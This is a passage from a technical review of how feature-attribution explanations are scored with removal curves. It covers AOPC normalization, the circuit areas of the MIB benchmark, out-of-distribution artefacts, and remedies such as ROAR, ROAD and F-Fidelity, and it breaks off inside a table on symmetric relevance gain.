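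This pattern would appear if the methods' curves crossed. On the electricity data, 13% of the input is about 130 features, so the second test includes many more of the LSTM's ranked features than the first. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the range, because the second test measures how soon the curve passes a threshold rather than the area under the curve. Ozyegen and colleagues recommend the first test to people who care about a fixed number of top features and the second for judging explanations in general. For the LSTM, following this advice would mean choosing SHAP for the first purpose and omission for the second.

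A short range also changes how the two orders of removal relate to each other. Lan and colleagues mask the most influential 20% of the tokens in one test and the least influential 20% in the other. They then measure how much the model's new answer overlaps with its original one. With the most influential tokens masked first, where less overlap is better, AtMan scored 0.78 and Attention Rollout 0.82. With the least influential masked first, where more overlap is better, AtMan scored 0.84 and Rollout 0.91. (AtMan weakens the model's attention to one token at a time, and Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers.)

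AtMan therefore did better at the top of the token ranking, and Rollout did better at the bottom. The order of the middle 60% of tokens did not affect either score. Lan and colleagues subtract one area from the other, which puts Rollout slightly ahead, 0.08 to 0.06.

Balfaqih and Arief found a clearer reversal by range, but in the stability of explanations rather than their faithfulness. They retrained each of their models 20 times and compared the SHAP rankings from different runs. Over all 47 features, the linear model was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two ensembles of decision trees. Among the top five features, the tree ensembles were the most stable, with overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76. Overlap here is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The tree ensembles had many features with scores near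 zero, and the order of these features changed from run to run, which lowered the correlation over the full list. Part of the reversal may come from the change of measure, but this noisy tail resembles the tail of a full removal sweep.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking of methods can be stable across cut-offs. Saifullah and colleagues ranked 13 methods by Sensitivity-N and a related score, faithfulness correlation, with 20%, 40% and 60% of the input removed. The rankings were very similar at all three levels, and the researchers concluded that one level may be enough for these scores. However, the result may not carry over to removal curves. Both scores involve removing *random* sets of features and comparing the drop in the model's output with the sum of those features' attribution scores. Random sets of 20% and 60% both include features from the whole attribution ranking, whereas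 changing the cut-off in a top-k test changes which part of that ranking is tested.

Saifullah and colleagues also found that many of the differences in rank were not statistically significant, and small leads are the easiest to reverse. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports areas for five methods on tabular data, computed by retraining the model after each removal. The methods typically differed by 0.007 on areas of about 0.4, and the confidence intervals of neighbouring methods overlapped. On Adult, an income dataset, removing the top 5 to 10% of features raised accuracy slightly above its starting value for all four methods based on gradients or Shapley values. A sweep that stopped there would have shown a gain from removing supposedly important features.

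### The circuit areas of MIB

Researchers also use these areas to study the inside of language models. A circuit is a part of a network that can produce a particular behaviour on its own, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, tests methods for finding circuits. A method scores the network's components and connections, and the benchmark keeps those with the highest scores. It gives the rest the values they would have for an input that calls for a different answer.

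Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on MIB. For a circuit C, with m as the model's preference for the correct answer over the other one, faithfulness is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full network) − m(empty circuit)]

Faithfulness (f) is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full network. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer. MIB plots f against the share of connections kept and calculates two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

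Competitors had to provide circuits of nine sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the network. Arad and colleagues say only that they approximate the areas with a Riemann sum, but judging by the published scores, they probably used the trapezoidal rule with the full network as a tenth point. Under that rule, circuits that recover nothing at any of the nine sizes have a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. If the sum stopped at 50%, such circuits would have a CMD of 0.50. Random circuits for the four language models score between 0.68 and 0.75 on CMD, and several of the weakest CPR scores are 0.26.

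The nine sizes are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the area uses a linear one. The intervals therefore have very different weights:

| Circuit size | Share of the area |
|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.2–0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.5–1% | 0.5% |
| 1–2% | 1% |
| 2–5% | 3% |
| 5–10% | 5% |
| 10–20% | 10% |
| 20–50% | 30% |
| 50–100% | 50% |

Seven of the nine circuits contain at most 10% of the network, yet the intervals up to 10% make up only a tenth of the area. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), the two scores cover a range of sizes to reward circuits that are both faithful and small. With these weights, small circuits earn little extra reward. A method whose circuits match the full network from 0.1% upwards has a CMD of 0. A method whose circuits recover nothing below 1% and match the network from there on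 needs ten times as many connections to do so, but its CMD is still only 0.0065.

Eight methods tested on GPT-2 have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on the task with Mary and John. A score of 0.03 could come from circuits that are off by 4% at every size, or from circuits that recover nothing up to 2% of the network and everything from 5% upwards. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though the second method would be useless to someone looking for a very small circuit.

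The best method also depends on which of the two areas is used. Hybrid-Ens, which averages the scores from four ways of finding circuits, has the highest CPR for GPT-2 on this task, at 2.43, but three other methods have a lower (better) CMD. Once the 0.25 from the full network is subtracted, Hybrid-Ens's CPR corresponds to an average faithfulness of about 2.9 over the nine circuits, weighted towards the largest. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* argues that CMD penalizes methods that correctly identify components with a negative effect, because these components enter the circuit due to their large absolute scores and lower its faithfulness. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* still reported CMD for Llama 3.1 models.

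The choice of axis alone can determine which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose one method's circuits recover 90% of the behaviour at all nine sizes, while another's recover none of it below 10% of the network and all of it from 10% upwards. On MIB's linear axis, the second method scores slightly better, with a CMD of 0.074 against 0.075. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, the first method scores much better on the same measurements, with 0.09 against 0.62.

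## Can the areas of two different models be compared?

Most of the comparisons so far have tested several attribution methods on the same model. Researchers also use the areas to compare models, for example to argue that a new way of training makes a model's explanations more faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC across models, and suspect some of the conclusions are wrong. The highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking can reach depend on the model and the input, so the same score can be excellent for one model and mediocre for another.

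### Perfect attributions with different scores

Edin and colleagues start with two linear models. Each has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1.0 when all four are present. In the first model the features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and in the second 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In a linear model these contributions are the correct attribution, so both models have a perfectly faithful explanation. Removing the features in the correct order gives these drops in the output:

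| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model has the higher comprehensiveness because it relies mainly on one feature. It also has the better sufficiency, 0.35 against 0.50, when the least relevant features are removed first. Even if its attribution makes the serious mistake of swapping the two most important features, its comprehensiveness is 0.775, which is higher than the first model gets for a perfect attribution.

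Relying on few features may well be a good property in a model, since it makes short explanations possible. But it is a property of the model, not a measure of how accurately an attribution describes that model. Edin and colleagues recommend measuring this property separately, with entropy. If a developer trains a text classifier to concentrate on fewer words and its comprehensiveness then goes up, the explanations may be no more accurate than before.

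Interactions between features have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues give two more models with four features. The OR model outputs 0.7 if the first *or* second feature is present, plus 0.3 if the third *or* fourth is. The AND model uses the same numbers but adds each one only if both features in the pair are present.

In the OR model, removing one feature of a pair achieves nothing until its partner goes too, so the best order gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. In the AND model, one feature from each pair is enough, and the best order gives 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. With four features there are only 24 orders to try:

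| Model | Lowest AOPC | Average over all orders | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model has a higher comprehensiveness score (0.65) than the best possible ranking for the OR model (0.60). Comparing the two models by this score would therefore favor the AND model's explanations, however poorly they ranked the features.

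### Normalizing by the attainable range

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the limits for the same model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The best ranking then gets 1 and the worst gets 0. (In the published paper, Edin and colleagues print a formula that subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0, but their algorithm subtracts the lowest.) The perfect attributions for the two linear models both score 1, and the attribution with the swapped features drops to 0.77. Sufficiency uses the same limits, with 0 as the best score.

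Normalization gives every model's scale the same two ends, but the score expected from a random ranking still differs between models. Averaged over all orders, it is 0.50 for both linear models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A normalized score of 0.6 is therefore well above chance for the OR model and below chance for the AND model. To tell whether a method beats chance, an evaluator still needs a random-ranking score for each model, normalized in the same way.

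### What it costs to find the limits

The exact version of the normalization tries all N! possible orders of N features, which is 24 orders for four features but about 479 million for twelve. Edin and colleagues used it only on texts with up to 12 features.

An evaluator can find the exact limits with far fewer runs of the model than one per order, because the output after each removal step depends only on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, so 4,096 runs are enough if the evaluator stores the results and then searches for the best and worst paths through them. This still becomes impossible for long texts, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets.

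For longer texts, Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with beam search. To find the upper limit, the algorithm

1. starts with an empty order,
2. extends every order it has kept by each of the remaining features,
3. adds the new drop in the output to the running total of each extended order,
4. keeps the B orders with the highest totals, where B is the beam size, and
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the orders contain all the features.

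A second search keeps the lowest totals and finds the lower limit. The two searches together need about B × N² runs of the model, compared with N runs for a plain AOPC. With a beam of 5 and BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, they took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

A small beam can miss the limits when features interact. With a beam of 1 in the OR model, all four features look equally useless at the first step. If the search picks the third, it then takes the fourth for an immediate gain of 0.3 and ends with an AOPC of 0.40, although the true upper limit is 0.60. These errors can only make the range too narrow, because each limit the search finds is the score of an actual order. A good attribution could then get a normalized score above 1. To guard against this, Edin and colleagues start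 with a beam of 1 and double it until the limits have stayed nearly the same twice in a row.

### Twelve language models

Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to twelve publicly available models based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The methods were Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP, DeepLift, attention weights, gradient times input, occlusion of one word at a time, and DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through all the layers of a transformer. The experiments covered five datasets: reviews from Yelp, IMDB and SST2, news articles from AG-News, and sentence pairs from SNLI.

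On 339 short Yelp reviews, the exact limits on AOPC differed widely between models. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. The limits also varied widely between reviews for the same model.

Edin and colleagues then ranked the models for each attribution method, and the methods for each model, before and after normalization. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses:

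| Longer texts from | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that about three in eight pairs of models switched order. Edin and colleagues describe the models' rankings as less stable than the methods' on every dataset. That holds for nine of the ten comparisons, though barely for comprehensiveness on SST2. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the models didn't change. The figures for SNLI and AG-News are rough, because only three models were trained on each, and one swap among three models lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.33.

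The effect was stronger on short texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that dilution brings the limits closer together on long ones.

AG-News also needed the most computation. A beam of 5 was enough for the other datasets, but the limits for AG-News settled only at a beam of 1,000, which takes about 1.4 million runs of the model for a typical 37-word article. Length can't be the reason, since the Yelp and IMDB reviews are longer. Edin and colleagues suggest that these models may depend on groups of words that must all be removed before the output changes, as in the OR model, but they haven't tested this.

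Large differences between models remained after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues think the RoBERTa model may violate assumptions of attribution methods, such as that features act independently. Different chance levels could also explain part of the gap, since they differ widely between the OR and AND models.

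The experiments make a good case against comparing raw areas across models. They don't show that any of the eleven earlier studies reached a wrong conclusion, because Edin and colleagues did not recompute those studies' scores.

### Methods within one model

The plain area is usually good enough for choosing an attribution method for a single model. Edin and colleagues recommend normalization in every other case, even when comparing two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values. They note that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

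On a single input there can't be any exceptions. All the methods share the same limits, so the normalization subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number, which leaves the order alone. The ranking can change only when an evaluator averages over many inputs. Suppose two methods explain two inputs of the same model:

| Input | Attainable AOPC | Method A | Method B | A, normalized | B, normalized |
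|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Mean | | 0.605 | 0.595 | 0.488 | 0.825 |

A has the better plain average, but B wins after normalization because the second input now counts as much as the first. It isn't obvious that it should, because if every ranking scores between 0.40 and 0.50 on an input, the choice of ranking makes little difference to the output, and the plain average reflects that. In the experiments, normalization rarely reversed the order of two methods. The lowest correlation for methods, 0.81 on SNLI, means that roughly one pair in ten changed places.

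Normalizing the areas magnifies small differences more when a model's attainable range is narrower. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) computed a similar area for all 3,628,800 orders of the ten features in Avila, a small tabular dataset. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.191 for a fully trained network and 0.001 for an untrained one. This supports the claim that the attainable range depends on the model, but normalizing the untrained network's scores would stretch differences in the third decimal place over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

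### Cheaper corrections

Other researchers have tried to make areas comparable without searching for the limits, most simply by correcting for the model's confidence. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) compared ten image classifiers using nine attribution methods. Across the classifiers, average deletion area had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average confidence, so one could largely predict the deletion scores without looking at the heatmaps. The paper advises against using insertion and deletion to compare models with different confidence levels.

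When two models differ in confidence, one can even score better on deletion area but worse on AOPC, although the two scores are equivalent. Suppose one model's output starts at 1.0 and averages 0.40 during removal, while another model's output is always 60% as large, starting at 0.60 and averaging 0.24. The second model has the better deletion area (0.24 against 0.40) but the worse AOPC (0.36 against 0.60).

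Dividing by the original output removes this difference. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) does this for every point of the deletion and insertion curves, using the class score before the model converts it to a probability. The area can then fall outside 0 to 1, because the score can rise above its starting value or drop below zero. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) also reports a "normalized AOPC", meant to make the score independent of the scale of the outputs. Edin's score has the same name, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

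Edin later used the simpler correction. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, of which he is the first author, divides comprehensiveness and sufficiency by the original output for seven large language models. Texts in BoolQ, one of its datasets, average 1,184 tokens, and a beam of 5 would take about seven million runs for a text of that length. On BoolQ, the paper's own method, GIM, has a comprehensiveness of 0.59 for the Gemma-2 model with 2 billion parameters and 0.43 for the one with 9 billion. By Edin's earlier argument, this difference does not show that GIM explains the larger model less faithfully. The paper mainly uses the scores to compare methods on the same model, and the objection is much weaker for such comparisons.

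A random ranking is another common reference. *EvalAttAI* (2023), one of the eleven studies that Edin and colleagues question, compares an ordinary image classifier with a robustly trained one and a Bayesian one. It rescales the results so that the random baseline equals one for every model. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) retrains the model after each removal, then divides the area between the attribution's curve and a random ranking's curve by a reference area.

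Scores can exceed 100% because that reference area is not a true upper limit. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), explanations found by beam search scored between 129% and 400% on this scale. The 129% came from bAbI-1, a set of simple reasoning questions, where the area was 45.9 points. The 400% came from a dataset with a similar area, 51.3 points, but a reference area about a third as large.

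Eiras-Franco and colleagues' Quality Gap Estimate is the score of an attribution's ranking minus the score of the reversed ranking, which takes only two evaluations. They designed it to show whether an explanation is better than the alternatives for the same prediction, with zero as the average. On Avila and another small dataset, its Kendall correlations with the original score over all possible rankings were 0.70 and 0.74. Matching this by subtracting the average score of random rankings took more than six of them. Still, a correlation of 0.70 means that the estimate reverses the order of 15% of pairs of rankings for the same input, which cannot happen with Edin's exact normalization.

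Applied to the perfect attributions for the two linear models, these corrections give:

| Correction | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divided by the original output | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divided by the average for random orders | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Minus the score of the reversed order | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Rescaled to the attainable range | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last row treats the two attributions as equally good. The reversed order also fails in another way for the AND model. Removing the first feature, then the third, fourth and second, gives an AOPC of 0.925, the highest attainable. The reverse order starts with the second and fourth features, which also come from different pairs, and scores the same. The gap between the two scores is therefore zero, which makes one of the best possible rankings look average.

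### Is the best removal order the best explanation?

Normalizing by the attainable range assumes that the removal order with the highest AOPC is the right standard. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) repeats Wang and Wang's objection that an algorithm can search directly for the order that changes the output most, and that the result need not reflect how the model works. Beam search for the upper limit is such an algorithm. In Hama and colleagues' example with three features, two of which overlap, the ranking by exact Shapley values would get a normalized score of 0.83. It falls short of 1 because Shapley values are not designed to maximize AOPC, even though the ranking is not wrong about the model.

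*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) replaces the cumulative curve with a score based on single deletions, designed to allow comparisons between models. The paper uses this score to rank 23 attribution methods and finds that models built to be explainable do much better than standard ones. Single deletions avoid the curve's limits, but they can miss redundant features because, as in the OR model, removing any one of them doesn't change the output.

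*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for a difference between attribution methods rather than between models. Its versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the sizes of the attribution scores, and may leave more of the text intact for one method than for another. The paper equalizes the share of the input that each method is expected to retain. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't adjust for how many words a model relies on.

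Plain AOPC is still used, often alongside other evidence. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which explains transformers trained on brain recordings, reports an adapted AOPC both on its own and relative to a random ranking. LRP explanations of single recordings did best by a wide margin, while a ranking based on gradient times input, averaged over many recordings, was only slightly better than random.

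*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) studies a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well on the same data. Besides AOPC, it reports how often two models with different top features each respond more strongly to their own top feature than to the other model's. Each comparison is made within one model, so a difference in confidence between the models can't determine the result. Edin's two linear models would pass, because the first loses 0.4 without its own top feature and 0.1 without the other's, and the second loses 0.7 and 0.2 respectively.

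## What besides the explanation moves the area?

Even with one model and a fixed grid of cut-offs, the area depends on more than the order of the features. A removal test assumes that the output falls because the model has lost information it relied on, but the output can also fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. A network's outputs on such out-of-distribution inputs are unreliable.

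Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, measured this effect by masking random features, without using any attribution. Four of their models had these accuracies, in percent:

| Model and data | Nothing masked | 5% masked | 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small photos (CIFAR-100) | 73.2 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| Vision transformer, the same photos | 50.3 | 46.2 | 39.9 |
| CNN, sensor readings from boilers | 82.2 | 68.9 | 57.9 |
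| LSTM, sentences (SST2) | 82.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 |

Masking a random tenth of the pixels lowers the ResNet's score by 31 points. The comparable drop for the text classifier is less than 3 points.

The loss grows with the share of features removed, and most steps in a wide sweep remove large shares. In a full sweep with equal steps, nine out of ten inputs are missing more than a tenth of their features, so most of the area comes from inputs on which this ResNet would do badly under any ranking. A shorter range helps, but the ResNet still loses 17 points when a random 5% of features is removed.

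The pattern of removed features also affects how far the curve falls, and this pattern differs between attribution methods. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares several attribution methods with random masking and concludes that the curve falls both because information is lost and because pixels are isolated from their surroundings. An attribution that scatters its top pixels across the image can therefore score better for reasons unrelated to what the model used.

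More natural replacement values don't always solve the problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. The curve for Integrated Gradients (IG) still fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a network. Occlusion and LRP did not produce such examples. Stopping the sweep early would give IG a better score because of its steep initial drop.

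Removing features from tabular data can create impossible records. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, give examples from network traffic, where the longest packet can't be shorter than the average one and some flags exist only under TCP. They prove that if a score depends on a model's outputs for such records, the model's outputs for valid records do not determine the score. Two detectors could therefore give the same output for every connection that can occur and still get different areas.

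Categorical features cause a similar problem, because models usually store them as several yes-or-no columns. Overwriting one column can produce a record with no category or with two. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found that curves rose and fell erratically when computed with separate columns. Treating each feature's columns as a single unit brought the curves closer to the expected steady decline.

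### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to test a model that has been trained on altered inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes attributions for the training images, replaces the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image, trains a new model of the same design on the results, and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution.

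The new model can rely on redundant features, which was one possible reason for the flat curves in Arreche and Abdallah's intrusion detectors. It can also learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose an attribution for a handwritten 7 marks exactly the pixels of the digit. Removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, and a new model can learn to recognize the digit from the hole. The model's accuracy then stays high, so the attribution gets a bad score even though it marked the right pixels.

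Zheng and colleagues tested ROAR on explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. They mixed noise into one method's heatmaps at six levels, from none to pure noise. A good test should rank the versions from cleanest to noisiest. For Grad-CAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between ROAR's order and the correct one was −0.99, an almost complete reversal. They blame the leak of information and possible problems with the training. The leak would fit the result, because noise breaks up the outline of the hole.

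ROAR is also slow. Evaluating two attribution methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 7,378 seconds, nearly all of it spent explaining 100,000 training images and training a new model for each method. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that ROAR can't grade a single explanation, because its result describes a whole dataset.

### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

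*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduced an alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), which keeps the original model and makes the removed region harder to recognize. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) describe its procedure, noisy linear interpolation, in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*. Each removed pixel gets a value based on its neighbours. Since some neighbours may be missing too, the evaluator has to solve a system of equations for all the removed pixels at once.

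For example, a row of four pixels might have the values 10, x, y and 40, where x and y are missing. If each missing pixel must equal the mean of its two neighbors, then x = (10 + y)/2 and y = (x + 40)/2. The solution, x = 20 and y = 30, gives a smooth transition with no visible edge. Adding a little noise makes the filled region harder to tell from the rest.

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, chose ROAD over deletion and insertion because those introduce artefacts, and over ROAR because retraining takes a lot of computation. But Vandersmissen and Oramas note that solving ROAD's equations makes it much slower than plain deletion. In their experiments, ROAD's scores correlated strongly with those of deletion with a blurred replacement, so they advise weighing its sounder theory against the extra time.

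Interpolating a single missing pixel removes hardly any information, because its neighbours usually allow a good guess at its value. Interpolating a large gap produces a smooth patch that hides what was there but may still look unnatural. ROAD should therefore give better scores to attributions that mark compact regions than to those that mark scattered pixels.

Generative models can produce more realistic replacements. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to fill gaps in microscope images with generated tissue. But a good enough generator might also restore the feature the evaluator meant to remove.

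### Fine-tuning on random gaps

F-Fidelity, the method proposed by Zheng and colleagues, combines some further training with a limit on how much is removed. The evaluator

1. copies the model and trains the copy further on inputs with up to 10% of the features masked at random,
2. selects the s features with the highest attribution scores,
3. removes a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input,
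4. repeats the removal 50 times with different random choices and averages the drop in accuracy, and
5. varies s from 5% to 95% of the input and computes the area.

The training masks don't depend on the attribution or the class, so the copy can't learn to infer the class from the shape of the removed region. One copy works for every attribution method, which cut the time for the two methods on Tiny-ImageNet to 4,026 seconds.

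The table shows how well each test recovered the known order of the noisy heatmaps, based on areas over the whole range of s. The signs are reversed from the published figures, so 1 means a perfect match with the known order and −1 means a complete reversal. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that also removes a random part of the top features, but without the extra training.

| Heatmaps and data | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
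|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad squared, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and LayerCAM is an alternative to Grad-CAM. F-Fidelity is the only test with a positive correlation in every row, though the correlation of 0.26 is weak. R-Fidelity does just as well in three rows, so the extra training made a difference only for Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100.

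On text, plain removal already had a correlation of 1.00 with the LSTM on both datasets and at least 0.94 with a transformer. Zheng and colleagues recommend first checking how much accuracy a model loses under random masking, and using the simpler test if the loss is small.

F-Fidelity's weak point is that it tests a copy of the model. Zheng and colleagues found that training with larger masks made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original model's predictions. Even training with the standard 10% masks lowered the vision transformer's accuracy on intact photos from 50.3% to 46.9% and raised the boiler CNN's from 82.2% to 86.4%. After this training, masking a tenth of the input still reduced the boiler model's accuracy to 63.9%. Because the test never removes more than 10% of the input, it can also miss evidence spread over a larger group of interchangeable features.

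### Can the curve reveal how many features matter?

Zheng and colleagues also argue that F-Fidelity can find the true size of an explanation. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 20 matter equally and the rest not at all, and the attribution ranks those 20 first. The test removes half of the top s pixels, up to a limit of 10:

| s | Pixels removed | Relevant pixels among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
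| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 | 2.5 |

Up to s = 20, the test removes more relevant pixels as s increases. Beyond that, it still removes 10 pixels but draws them from a pool that contains more and more irrelevant ones. The drop in accuracy is therefore largest at s = 20, the number of relevant pixels.

The curve can also have a plateau instead of a clear peak. If 30 pixels matter, the test removes 10 relevant pixels at any s from 20 to 30, so the curve is flat over that range. The left end is at 20 because the test removes half the pixels, up to a limit of 10. Lowering the limit to 5 moves the left end to 10, but the right end stays at 30. An evaluator can therefore find the number of relevant pixels by changing the settings and seeing which end doesn't move.

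Zheng and colleagues proved a general version for attributions based on exact Shapley values and inputs whose features fall into distinct tiers of importance. They tested it on coloured digits that filled 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the image, and could recover the digit's size from the curves, although the bends were more gradual than in the theory. The result holds only if the attribution already ranks the features correctly. For the experiment, they also assumed that the classifier uses all the pixels of the digit.

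### Scattered and smooth heatmaps

The Grad-CAM results show how strongly the pattern of an attribution can affect its score. With plain removal on CIFAR-100, noisier heatmaps got *better* areas, with a correlation of −0.81. Clean Grad-CAM heatmaps consist of smooth blobs, and noise scatters the pixels that are removed first.

Vandersmissen and Oramas did the opposite and smoothed scattered heatmaps. They blurred the attributions from IG and SmoothGrad and evaluated them again with the same ResNet-50. Lower is better for deletion and ROAD, and higher is better for insertion:

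| Attribution | Deletion | ROAD | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.059 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| IG, blurred | 0.134 | 0.213 | 0.550 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.447 | 0.387 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.565 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.642 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.616 |

Of the eight methods in the study, IG was the best on deletion and the second worst on ROAD. After blurring, IG was no longer the best on deletion, but its ROAD score improved. Blurring also moved SmoothGrad from last place on ROAD to third. A blur adds no knowledge of the network, so an improvement this large probably reflects the test more than faithfulness. Such an improvement would also be expected if interpolation restores scattered pixels.

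Vandersmissen and Oramas attribute the pattern to sparsity. Convolutional networks respond to connected regions, so a few compact patches raise the output quickly during insertion. Removing the pixels with the largest gradients makes the output drop sharply, much as in an adversarial attack. An evaluator who reports both a sparsity area and a deletion area may therefore be rewarding the same property twice.

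Mehrotra and colleagues varied sparsity within one method and found only a small effect on the ROAD score (reported as an AOPC, so higher is better). Cutting the maximum number of features in each group that their heatmaps highlight from 5,000 to 250 raised the Gini index from 0.85 to 0.99 and the ROAD score from 0.37 to 0.42. *H-Sets* interprets this as a sign that a few features are enough to explain the predictions. But very sparse heatmaps leave most pixels tied at zero, so the attribution doesn't determine their order in the later steps of the sweep.

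### Subtracting one order of removal from the other

In all five rows of the table of noisy heatmaps, every test, including plain removal and ROAR, recovered the correct ranking perfectly when it removed the *least* relevant features first. A likely reason is that unnatural inputs lower the output in both removal orders, but a low output counts in favour of the attribution when the most relevant features go first and against it when the least relevant do. Scattered pixels thus help a noisy heatmap in the first case and hurt it in the second.

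Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, use both orders to deal with the great variety of replacement values, which range from a simple mean to inpainting with diffusion models. Their score is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = area with the least relevant features removed first − area with the most relevant features removed first

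Both areas lie under the output curve, and higher is better. Suppose two attributions are equally faithful and, without any artefacts, would both have areas of 0.70 and 0.40. One of them scatters its pixels, and the unnatural inputs lower both of its areas by 0.15:

| Attribution | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
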